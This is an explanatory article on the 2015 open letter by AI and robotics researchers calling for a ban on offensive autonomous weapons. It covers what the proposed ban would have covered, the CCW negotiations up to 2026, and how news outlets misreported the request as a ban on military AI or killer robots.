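# The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons and its reporting as a call to ban military AI

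## What the 2015 letter said and how it was released

In July 2015 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics published *Autonomous Weapons: an Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers*, which called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, hosts the letter, which is under 500 words long, and its list of signatures. In the letter, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. Campaigners and journalists often call such weapons "killer robots". Many headlines reported the letter as a call to ban killer robots, and a few as a call to ban military AI, which would cover every military use of AI, including translation and logistics.

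### The four paragraphs

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons in its opening paragraph. The definition includes, for example, armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain preset criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". The researchers added that states could field autonomous weapons within years rather than decades, "practically if not legally", and that the stakes were high, noting that others had already described these weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

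Not everyone accepted that timetable. In a later account of his part in the debate, Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the letter's main authors, recalled that arms-control groups expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". *No sci-fi joke* (2015), by the news agency AFP, quoted Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, who thought the world was still far from making military robots that kill. In an NPR interview, the core of KPBS's *Researchers Warn Against 'Autonomous Weapons' Arms Race*, Russell gave the example of sentry robots in Korea's Demilitarized Zone that could track a person over two miles and had a switch for firing without a human's approval.

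The second paragraph is the longest and contains the main argument. The researchers acknowledged arguments for and against autonomous weapons, such as that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties but also makes it easier to go to war. They said the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. If any major military power pushed ahead, they argued, a race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", as common as the assault rifle. They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The researchers thought the weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

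The letter argues that autonomous weapons would be cheap and would spread. It doesn't mention machines mistaking civilians for soldiers, or who would answer for such a mistake, although these were standard objections at the time. When Human Rights Watch first approached Russell in 2013, it warned that robots might accidentally target children with toy guns. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay from the campaign for a ban that appeared a week after the letter, listed the difficulty of telling civilians from combatants first among its reasons. Russell came to regard that emphasis as a strategic mistake. He wanted to appeal to governments' self-interest, and he worried more about numbers, because a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill with three grams of explosive, a shipping container might hold a million of them,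 and nobody would need to supervise each one. Better target recognition does not resolve this worry and probably makes it worse, since a weapon that identifies its victims reliably is more useful to someone who wants to kill a particular group.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales who helped draft the letter, wrote an article for The Conversation to accompany its release. In it he addressed the problem that terrorists and warlords do not sign treaties. He conceded that a ban would not stop the technology, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. But he argued that a ban would stigmatize such weapons and keep arms makers from selling them, so small groups would have to develop their own.

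At the end of the paragraph, the researchers wrote that AI can make battlefields safer in many ways, especially for civilians, "without creating new tools for killing people". This sentence recommends some military uses of AI, so a call to ban military AI could not contain it. Communications of the ACM (2015), the magazine of the main American computing society, gave robotic mine clearing and machine translation between soldiers and civilians as examples. However, in the same paragraph the researchers also wrote more loosely of "AI weapon development" and "a military AI arms race", neither of which is limited to weapons that choose their own targets.

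In the third paragraph, the signatories compared their field to chemistry and biology, where few scientists want to make chemical or biological weapons, and wrote that most AI researchers likewise have no wish to build AI weapons. They added that these researchers do not want others to tarnish the field by doing so and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's future benefits. The signatories cited as precedents the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported, and the treaties against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers, which most physicists had supported.

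Two of these precedents are especially relevant to what the organisers were attempting. According to Russell, a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass killing. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that these weapons would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. Walsh's article relied on the second precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, because it came into force in 1998, before any army had used such lasers in battle.

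In the letter's fourth paragraph, the researchers write that AI has great potential to benefit humanity and that the field should aim to do so. They call starting a military AI arms race "a bad idea" and propose the ban quoted at the start to prevent it. The ban would cover only weapons that are "offensive" and "beyond meaningful human control". The researchers defined neither term, which has contributed to much of the later dispute over the letter's scope.

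### A letter without an addressee

In their closing request, the researchers did not specify who should impose the ban. They named no addressee and did not mention the United Nations. They cited treaties only as precedents, and did not ask for a new one by name or suggest a forum that might negotiate it.

The organisers themselves described the letter as an appeal to the UN. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that it "urges the United Nations to support a ban", and he told Communications of the ACM that its purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". Allies and reporters followed with similar descriptions. The Cambridge research centre CSER, which shares a co-founder with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), announced an open letter "to the United Nations". International Business Times' *AI weapons ban* described the signatories as urging "world governments". These accounts fairly reflect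 what the organisers wanted, but the letter's text makes no such appeal. A later letter, for which Walsh was again a key organiser, did appeal to the UN, and was signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies (FLI, *Killer robots*, 2017).

The talks Walsh had in mind took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983 that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The United Nations' *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) explains that the treaty's member states, which then numbered 120, can negotiate new protocols to add to the existing five. One of the five bans blinding lasers, and Human Rights Watch was urging states to treat that ban as a model for autonomous weapons.

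Pressure for a sixth protocol came mainly from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in London in 2013 that by August 2015 had 54 non-governmental organisations from 25 countries. It wanted states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. In *Report on Activities*, its coordinator, Mary Wareham (2015), recorded where governments stood after the CCW's second meeting of experts, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015. Ninety countries attended. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their support for a pre-emptive ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them. Only the United States and Israel said openly that they were keeping the option of acquiring such weapons. Britain, Canada, France and Japan said they had no plans to acquire any, but they did not support a new law.

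Limited agreement had formed around "meaningful human control", a phrase for the degree of human judgement that should be kept in a use of force. Two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate mentioned a need for meaningful, effective or adequate control. France found the idea "too vague", and the American delegation preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Campaign considered the phrase equivalent to its own demand, and Wareham wrote that banning fully autonomous weapons and requiring meaningful human control would have the same result. The researchers used the phrase in their request, borrowing it from a negotiation in which governments already disagreed about its meaning.

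The meeting was not meant to make decisions, and it made none. States would decide by consensus on 13 November whether to continue the talks, and the Campaign hoped they would set up a formal group of governmental experts, which could lead to treaty negotiations. The letter came out between the meeting and the November decision. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), states agreed in November to hold a third meeting of experts in April 2016.

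### Who wrote it

The letter grew out of the April meeting, which Russell had addressed as an invited AI expert. He had hoped that the prospect of cheap weapons of mass destruction would move the major military powers. Instead, he recalled, he was very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. Supporters of a treaty within the AI community concluded that they "would need more than PowerPoint presentations". NPR credited Russell with the idea for the letter.

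Walsh's university, UNSW (2015), said he helped draft the letter, and Walsh (2015) claimed in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* that he helped "instigate" it. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of FLI, ran the institute's work on the letter. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI "helped organize" it. FLI also verified the signatures.

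Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, also helped draft the letter, according to Article 36's *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned*, though she gets less attention than the other three contributors. Article 36 is a disarmament group that co-founded the Campaign. Roff belonged to another of the Campaign's founding groups, and FLI was funding her joint project with Article 36 on the concept of meaningful human control. The researchers' letter and the campaigners' ban were separate texts, but the people behind them knew each other well, which may help explain why reporters so readily treated the two as one.

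### The release

Sources date the release to 27, 28 or 29 July. Huddleston (2015), in the Fortune story *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, reported that the letter was released on Monday 27 July. The story was published at 2:07 that afternoon, New York time. Russell and Walsh formally announced the letter the next day at a press conference in Buenos Aires, during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main gatherings. Walsh had advertised the press conference for 9 pm Australian eastern time on 28 July, which is 8 am in Buenos Aires. That fits IJCAI's *Session Schedule* (2015), which lists the first session that Tuesday at 8:30. The letter had therefore been in the news for about 17 hours when the press conference began.

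The letter is usually dated 28 July, the day it was announced. FLI's phrase "at the opening" of the conference is slightly imprecise, because the opening itself was scheduled for Monday evening. In a post dated 29 July, Tegmark described the press conference as "today". FLI's current page for the letter gives its publication date as 9 February 2016, more than six months too late.

### The signatures

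FLI kept two lists of signatories, one for AI and robotics researchers and one for everybody else. The most famous names are on the second. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, a copy from the first days, lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak under "other endorsers", along with Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Tegmark. The researchers' list includes Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) that the signatories also included more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. Reporters often merged the lists. Communications of the ACM put Musk and Hawking among "artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics researchers", and AFP called the signatories "around 1,000 technology chiefs".

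The day before the announcement, the letter had signatures from over 1,000 researchers and nearly 1,000 people from other fields, according to Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015). The number of signatories from other fields then rose sharply. Musk had asked his Twitter followers to sign, which presumably helped. A later copy of the letter from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has no exact date, but judging by its figures, it appears to be from between mid-August and October.

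| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Other endorsers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | over 1,000 | nearly 1,000 | Elektor |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| about the start of August 2015 | 2,274 | 12,904 | Portside |
| between mid-August and October 2015 | 2,981 | 17,190 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | over 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
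| by spring 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Russell |

The Future of Life Institute gives the highest total, 34,378 signatories, on the letter's page, without a date or a breakdown by list. By Russell's figures, about one in seven signatories was an AI or robotics researcher, so it would be wrong to say that "more than 30,000 researchers" signed.

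## What the proposed ban would and would not have covered

The signatories asked for a ban with three limits, "offensive", "autonomous" and "beyond meaningful human control", each of which may narrow what it covers. Paul Scharre, who ran a project on autonomy and ethics at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded the day after the announcement in *The Open Letter on the Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (2015). He called the letter a valuable step forward, but asked how anyone would tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, how to define an autonomous weapon, and what meaningful human control entails.

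### "Offensive"

The word "offensive" exempts defensive weapons. Walsh wrote in his article for The Conversation that conventional forces could "still use any defensive technologies they like to protect themselves". Scharre objected that most countries have a ministry of defence, not of offence, presumably meaning that any government could call its weapons defensive. The same air-defence missile can protect a city or an invading army, so "offensive" describes a weapon's use better than the weapon itself.

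Russell told Communications of the ACM that the letter was deliberately worded to urge a ban on autonomous lethal weapons and to commit its signatories to nothing more. He said a person could, in theory, consistently argue for the ban while developing AI weapons, for example to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack by a larger enemy. He added that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, because "they don't kill anyone".

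The letter does not use the word "lethal", and the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons differs from the line between offensive and defensive ones. An anti-missile missile is exempt either way, since it is defensive and its target is a machine. A sentry gun that guards a border and kills intruders is defensive, so Walsh's exemption would allow it, but it is also lethal, so the ban Russell described would include it. If an autonomous aircraft that flies into enemy territory and jams radars counts as a weapon, it is an offensive one, so the letter's wording covers it even though it kills nobody.

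A weapon can be lethal even if it is not meant to target people. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, which appeared the week after the letter, described a hypothetical swarm of drones that attack only other drones. The swarm would resemble a missile defence system and seem harmless to people, but if it found enemy drones in a crowd, it might react faster than any person could and explode among civilians.

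### "Autonomous"

The restriction to autonomous weapons would have excluded most military AI from the proposed ban. The ban would not have covered weapons whose targets a person chooses, however much AI they contain, or anything that is not a weapon.

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), who criticized the letter, explain this limit most clearly in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They wrote that for centuries soldiers had aimed at a particular target before firing, whereas with an autonomous weapon someone sets a rule and the machine attacks whatever fits it. This explains the letter's examples, since a person who launches an ordinary cruise missile has chosen what it will hit, while a person who launches the armed quadcopter has only described what it should attack.

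The rule for selecting targets need not involve AI. Ganascia and colleagues contrasted the criterion "target is moving", which requires no AI, with the criterion that a target resembles a given sketch and tries to hide. The letter's definition would cover a crude weapon that fires at anything that moves, but not a sophisticated AI weapon under a pilot's control.

Walsh admitted that the boundary was vague, telling Communications of the ACM that there were "many shades of grey". Someone could argue, he said, that autonomous weapons already existed, since "fire and forget", the term for missiles that need no guidance after launch, sounds a lot like autonomy. He said the researchers had deliberately left the matter open for diplomats to bargain over at the end of negotiations, when they would take a pragmatic view of what "autonomous" means. This is compatible with Russell's statement that the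 language was deliberate, because the organisers could choose their limits carefully and still leave borderline cases to others. The vagueness meant that signatories could not tell exactly which existing weapons they were asking governments to ban.

Ganascia and colleagues complained that the researchers had taken their definition from a 2012 Pentagon directive and shortened it. That source is plausible because Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of these weapons to the same directive, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The directive covers a weapon that, "once activated", "can select and engage targets" with no "further intervention" from its operator, and expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override.

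The letter says that autonomous weapons "select and engage targets without human intervention". Taken literally, this describes almost nothing, because a person switches on every weapon. The Pentagon's directive avoids that problem with the words "once activated" and "further intervention", so switching the weapon on does not count. The directive also includes supervised weapons, such as a gun that fires by itself while an operator watches, ready to switch it off. The letter leaves that case open. Because the directive says "can", it covers any weapon able to select and engage targets by itself, even if its owner uses it in another way. Most readers probably understood the letter's shorter definition well enough, but it is a poor guide to weapons with more than one mode.

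### "Beyond meaningful human control"

Article 36, a disarmament group working with Roff, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to define what critics of autonomous weapons wanted, according to Popular Science (which misprints the group's name as Article 26). Roff told the magazine that people now cited the phrase very often, but that the question had become "we all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?" To help answer it, she was building a database of semi-autonomous weapons, starting with those of the five countries that export and import the most. Article 36 wanted states to recognise that humans must keep meaningful control over "individual attacks", which is stricter than requiring control only over the decision to deploy a weapon.

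In the letter's request, the phrase has two possible readings:

- It may merely describe autonomous weapons. If every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is beyond meaningful human control, the phrase says what is wrong with these weapons and removes nothing from the ban.
- It may narrow the class. If some autonomous weapons remain under meaningful human control, those would stay legal. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, then releases a weapon that hunts warships there for one hour. Nobody intervenes after the launch, but a person has decided where, when and against what the weapon may act.

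The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The last four words could describe all offensive autonomous weapons, or they could limit the ban to those beyond such control. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigned for a ban, chose the first reading when he wrote in Scientific American that the letter concerned offensive autonomous weapons, "which could target and fire weapons without meaningful human control". The organisers probably meant this too, since the campaigners around them treated a ban on fully autonomous weapons and a requirement of human control as equivalent. But the phrase would be redundant on the first reading, and a government that wanted to keep its autonomous weapons would have good reason to prefer the second.

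On either reading, the phrase "beyond meaningful human control" does not extend the ban, because the quality of human control matters only if a weapon is autonomous.

### The wording applied to cases

The table applies the letter's wording to nine weapons and military uses of AI.

| Weapon or use | Within the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armed quadcopter that hunts people | Yes, when used to attack | It finds and kills people who meet preset criteria |
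| Cruise missile | No | People choose its target; the researchers excluded it by name |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | It may kill, but people make all the targeting decisions |
| Anti-missile interceptor | No | It may choose and engage targets by itself, but it is defensive |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Unclear | It can kill without a person's approval, but it guards a border |
| Mine-clearing robot | No | It is not a weapon |
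| Battlefield translation | No | It is not a weapon |
| Target identification where a person decides to fire | No | The software does not engage the target |
| Maven in the 2026 Iran war | No, if a person makes the final decision | The system helps to find targets, and a person decides on the strike |

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that Samsung developed for South Korea's border with the North. It appears to be the kind of machine Russell described to NPR, with a switch that lets it fire without a human's approval. While an operator approves each shot, the gun is a remotely controlled weapon. Once someone switches it to fire without approval, it meets the letter's definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether the ban would then apply depends on the meaning of "offensive". The gun would remain legal under Walsh's exemption for defensive technologies, but not under Russell's description of the ban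 as one on lethal weapons.

The organisers favoured using AI to identify targets. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that algorithms could identify targets more accurately while humans made the final decision to fire. He thought this would help prevent disasters like the one in 1988, when the US warship Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, is a large-scale example of this arrangement. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web,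 June 2026).

If Amodei is right, Maven falls outside the ban, even though it is military AI and people died in the strikes. A thousand targets a day is about one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the rate alone does not show how carefully anyone checked them. However, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

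A hurried approval may well fall short of meaningful control, but Maven would still be outside the ban the letter requested, because a person who approves a strike has intervened. The ban would cover such a system only if the approval were so empty that it did not count as human intervention at all.

### AI weapons and autonomous weapons

Ganascia and colleagues also argued that the researchers had failed to distinguish autonomous weapons from AI weapons. The letter uses "autonomous weapons", "AI weapons" and "AI arms race" interchangeably. The three critics pointed out that software that plans a weapon's path does not make the weapon autonomous, and that an autopilot may work without any AI.

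The letter uses the term "AI weapons", which on an ordinary reading includes a guided missile with AI in its navigation system. But its closing request mentions only autonomous weapons, so the loose wording elsewhere affects the argument for the ban, not what the ban would cover.

The critics went too far in adding that the case against autonomous weapons would apply equally to all other military uses of AI. The letter's main argument, that cheap autonomous weapons would spread, is no reason to oppose translation software or mine clearing.

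Ganascia and colleagues also called the request somewhat irrelevant because, they said, the Pentagon had imposed a ten-year moratorium on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in 2012. They seem to be mistaken about the moratorium. Scharre described the Pentagon's policy as "strict guidelines", and a passage they themselves quote from the directive permits autonomous weapons for some purposes, such as non-lethal electronic attacks on equipment.

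### Where the 2026 CCW text draws the line

Eleven years after the letter, governments bargained over the definitions, as Walsh had expected. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed.

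The report characterises such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of killing in the process, without its operator intervening. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The word "offensive" does not appear in this definition or anywhere in an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the definition depends on what a system can do. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he said that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters, and that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and not adopted them. An exemption for defensive weapons would depend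 on their purpose, so it would not fit the definition. A sentry gun that can kill intruders by itself is a lethal autonomous weapon under the definition, even while its operator keeps it in manual mode.

Russell used the word "lethal", which the letter did not. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded that the chair had removed a passage defining the word, but the final definition still refers to loss of life. It would therefore probably exclude an interceptor that can hit only missiles, but probably cover one that can also shoot down a crewed aircraft. Governments can still revise the definition, since the 2025 draft allowed certain types of systems to be excluded later, and Turkey noted before the adoption that the final definition was also without prejudice to future understandings.

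The chair's explanation also separates the quadcopter from the cruise missile, much as the letter does. He distinguished between attack planners choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and planners giving the system a category of targets and letting it determine which to attack. Supplying the category does not exclude a weapon from the definition.

It is less clear whether systems like Maven would be covered. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, judged that an earlier draft would not cover AI that only informs targeting decisions. Sari warns that the final wording is looser. It refers to components "operating together" where earlier drafts required functional integration, so sensors and analytical software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they can supply one with information.

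The largest difference from the letter is that meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The 2025 draft prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that armed forces cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For the rest, it drops the word "meaningful" and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by measures such as limiting the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Under the draft, a weapon can thus act without an operator's intervention and still be under human control, as the narrower reading of the letter's last phrase also assumes.

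The draft of July 2026 also did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, the letter's first example. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for such a prohibition in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), saying it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. The last round of bargaining seems to have weakened the text further. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing from the resulting text.

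The text is not yet the basis of treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's review conference ended on 21 November with a decision only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", and the final wording no longer included a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

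## How news outlets worded the request

The fullest record of the coverage is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots*, compiled by Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch. It lists 1,821 articles from 10 July to 25 August 2015, of which 594 are in English and the rest in 40 other languages. Many entries are copies of one another, and about 50 outlets ran the same AFP story. The list leaves out a Gizmodo article discussed below, and it gives only one headline per article, although at least one outlet, Fortune, later changed its headline.

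### The headlines of 27 July

Reporters who wrote on 27 July could work from the letter itself and had few earlier stories to copy, so that day's headlines are the best sample of how the press first interpreted it. The table covers 60 headlines, all from English articles about the letter that the list dates to that day. It leaves out reprints, even those with new headlines, and stories about a question-and-answer session that Hawking was about to hold on Reddit.

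A headline counts as reporting a ban if it contains the word "ban" or an equivalent, such as "outlaw", "stop" or "keep AI out of". A headline with two things to ban goes under the broader one.

| What the headline would ban | Headlines | Difference from the letter's request |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI or AI warfare | 3 | Includes AI that selects no targets |
| Military robots | 2 | Includes unarmed robots |
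| AI weapons | 4 | Includes weapons whose targets a person chooses |
| Killer robots | 10 | Right subject under a popular name, without the other limits |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | Right subject, without the other limits |
| Nothing (a warning or a worry only) | 29 | Leaves out the request |

Another reader might move a few headlines to a different row, but the first row would stay small. "We Must Ban the 'Kalashnikovs of Tomorrow'", from eNews Park Forest, is under autonomous weapons because that is what the researchers meant by the phrase. Popular Mechanics' "Do We Need To Ban Killer AI?" is under AI weapons, although it is a question.

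Nearly half of the 60 headlines from 27 July, including the Financial Times' "Tech leaders warn of killer robot arms race", did not mention a ban. Of the 31 that did, 22 correctly identified what would be banned. None of the 60 contains the word "offensive" or mentions human control. ZDNet kept "offensive" the next day, but wrote "AI weapons" instead of "autonomous weapons".

The three headlines in the first row came from ValueWalk, ExtremeTech and The Guardian. Only ValueWalk's, "Elon Musk, Others Call For Military Artificial Intelligence Ban", mentions military AI alone. ExtremeTech wrote "Ban AI warfare, autonomous weapons", and The Guardian wrote that the signatories "urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons". Both outlets included the weapons the letter was about, but listed them second, so a reader would think the researchers also wanted to ban AI in warfare generally.

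More headlines of this kind followed, according to the list from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On 28 July TechWorm reported a call for a "total ban on military AI and autonomous weapons", and Capital Berg wrote that Musk and Hawking wanted to ban "militarized AIs". The Empire State Tribune announced a "Ban on Military Intelligence", though military intelligence is different from military AI. ZME Science was still using the phrase "autonomous weapons and military AI" on 7 August. The Guardian itself had moved closer to the letter's wording by 30 July, when it reported opposition to "autonomous warfare".

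The mistake may have been more common in other languages than the English headlines suggest. Seven of the 14 Bulgarian headlines on the list are against military AI or the militarisation of AI, and four of those mention a ban. A Turkish headline, listed under Croatian, calls for an end to the production of all AI.

### "Killer robots" and "military AI"

Reporting the request as a ban on "military AI" gets its subject entirely wrong. "Killer robots" is a much smaller mistake, because readers still learn roughly what the researchers wanted to ban. They miss only that the ban was limited to offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control.

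"AI weapons" is a broader term than "autonomous weapons" but narrower than "military AI", because it covers only weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. Editors still use "AI weapons" and "killer robots" interchangeably. In July 2026 Semafor reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a ban on "killer robots", but used "ban on AI weapons" in the story's web address.

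### The stories under the headlines

Many readers who went past the headline could find the exact request. Newcomb's (2015) ABC News story, *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want to Save the World From Killer Robots*, ended by quoting the letter's closing sentence in full, and the caption of its main photograph kept the word "offensive". But Newcomb wrongly defined autonomous weapons as "artillery" that can search for and kill people. She had turned the letter's example, the armed quadcopter, into the definition and mislabeled it as artillery.

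AFP's *No sci-fi joke* likewise had "killer robots" in its headline and the exact request in its text, though only about halfway down. It also quoted the researchers' sentence about AI making battlefields safer. But two photo captions were about Arnold Schwarzenegger's "Terminator" films and Hawking's warning that AI threatens mankind, neither of which has much to do with a weapons treaty.

NPR's headline mentioned an arms race but not a ban. The article's first sentence, in the copy that KPBS published, said the signatories were urging a ban on "offensive military weapons that don't rely on human control". This is a good paraphrase even though the reporter left out "autonomous", since a weapon that does not rely on human control is more or less autonomous. Leaving out "meaningful" matters more, because a person might nominally supervise a weapon without controlling it in any useful sense.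 The reporter later wrote that the signatories were urging an international treaty, though the letter does not explicitly call for one.

Some errors were in the body of an article rather than its headline. Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* has "AI Weapons" in its headline and quotes the letter's full phrase in its first sentence. Near the end, the writer added that FLI was appealing to researchers not to build "any system that would contribute to the militarization of autonomous systems". The letter calls for a ban on one class of weapon and does not ask researchers to boycott military work. A roboticist who followed Gizmodo's version would have to refuse to build an autonomous mine-clearing robot for military use.

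Huddleston's story in Fortune and its headline were nearly accurate, and the story correctly distinguished autonomous weapons from remotely controlled drones. But he didn't quote the letter's closing sentence, so the article never uses the word "offensive" or mentions human control. Readers would have understood that the ban concerned autonomous weapons, but not that defensive ones were exempt.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk, Hawking*, whose full headline includes "terminate killer robots before they terminate us", did report that the ban would cover only weapons that humans "have no meaningful control over". This is close to the letter's meaning, but the Monitor was wrong to put the phrase in quotation marks, because those words are not in the letter.

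### Where the wider wording came from

Headline writers probably dropped the limits to save space, but that does not explain why a few wrote "military AI". ValueWalk's "Military Artificial Intelligence" is longer than "autonomous weapons", and deleting "warfare AI and" would have made The Guardian's headline shorter and more accurate.

Celebrity names took up some of the space in the headlines. Of the 60 headlines from 27 July, 48 mention Musk, Hawking or Wozniak, and none mentions Russell, Walsh or Tegmark. But the 12 headlines without a celebrity also omit both limits, including sober ones such as KurzweilAI's "AI and robotics researchers call for global ban on autonomous weapons", so the names are unlikely to be the main reason for the omission.

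Editors also had freedom in how they presented the story. The New York Times published its story under a headline about a "Ban on Military Robots". Judging by the web addresses that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded, The Irish Times presented the same story as a warning about a killer robots arms race, and The Straits Times presented it as a call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times's version of the AFP story seems to have included the phrase "weapons that select targets using artificial intelligence", which is close to the letter's own definition.

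The phrase "military AI" most likely came from the letter itself. Its last sentence begins "Starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea" and ends with a request for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons to prevent such a race. A hurried reader could combine the two parts and conclude that the letter requested a ban on military AI. CBC News and TechWeekEurope avoided this mistake by reporting only that the signatories warned of a military AI arms race. Outlets that reported a ban on "AI weapons" were using the researchers' own term, which appears twice in the letter but not in the request.

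Musk worded the request even more loosely, tweeting, "If you're against a military AI arms race, please sign this open letter," according to AFP's *No sci-fi joke*. Someone who saw only the tweet would not have known that the letter was about autonomous weapons. There is no direct evidence that a headline writer relied on the tweet, but ValueWalk's headline names only Musk.

Russell's remarks to NPR could also have encouraged a wider reading. In the interview, which KPBS republished, he said researchers could do many things "other than making better ways to kill people", which is an objection to working on any weapon, autonomous or not.

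Some outlets probably copied the wording from others. Gizmodo credited The Guardian for its story. On 27 July, the Bulgarian newspaper Dnevnik ran a headline that listed Musk, Wozniak and Hawking in the same order as The Guardian, then mentioned a ban on autonomous weapons and military AI. If Dnevnik and others took their wording from The Guardian, several of the mistaken headlines resulted from one editor's choice.

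The Campaign had "killer robots" in its name, and 20 of the 60 headlines contain the term, ten of which also mention a ban. The organisers used it too. Walsh's article for The Conversation is titled "Open letter: we must stop killer robots before they are built", though editors often write such titles. In the text, Walsh wrote four times of banning "offensive autonomous weapons" and mentioned killer robots once, as a colloquial name for them. He did not mention human control, which appears only in the letter reprinted below his article.

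Three years later, Walsh objected to the term. In an extract from his book *2062*, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs ran as *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, he wrote that the weapons were what "the media call 'killer robots'", and that the name made people imagine the Terminator and technology that is a long way off. He was more worried about "stupid AI", simple machines that people would trust with life-and-death decisions before the machines were capable of making them. One example was a Predator drone with a computer in place of the soldier who decides when to fire.

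The objection is reasonable, since a reader who pictures the Terminator may well conclude that a ban can wait. But Walsh was not quite fair to the media, who got the term from campaigners and the title of his own article. He also used it himself later in the same extract, when he wrote of "a strong moral argument against killer robots".

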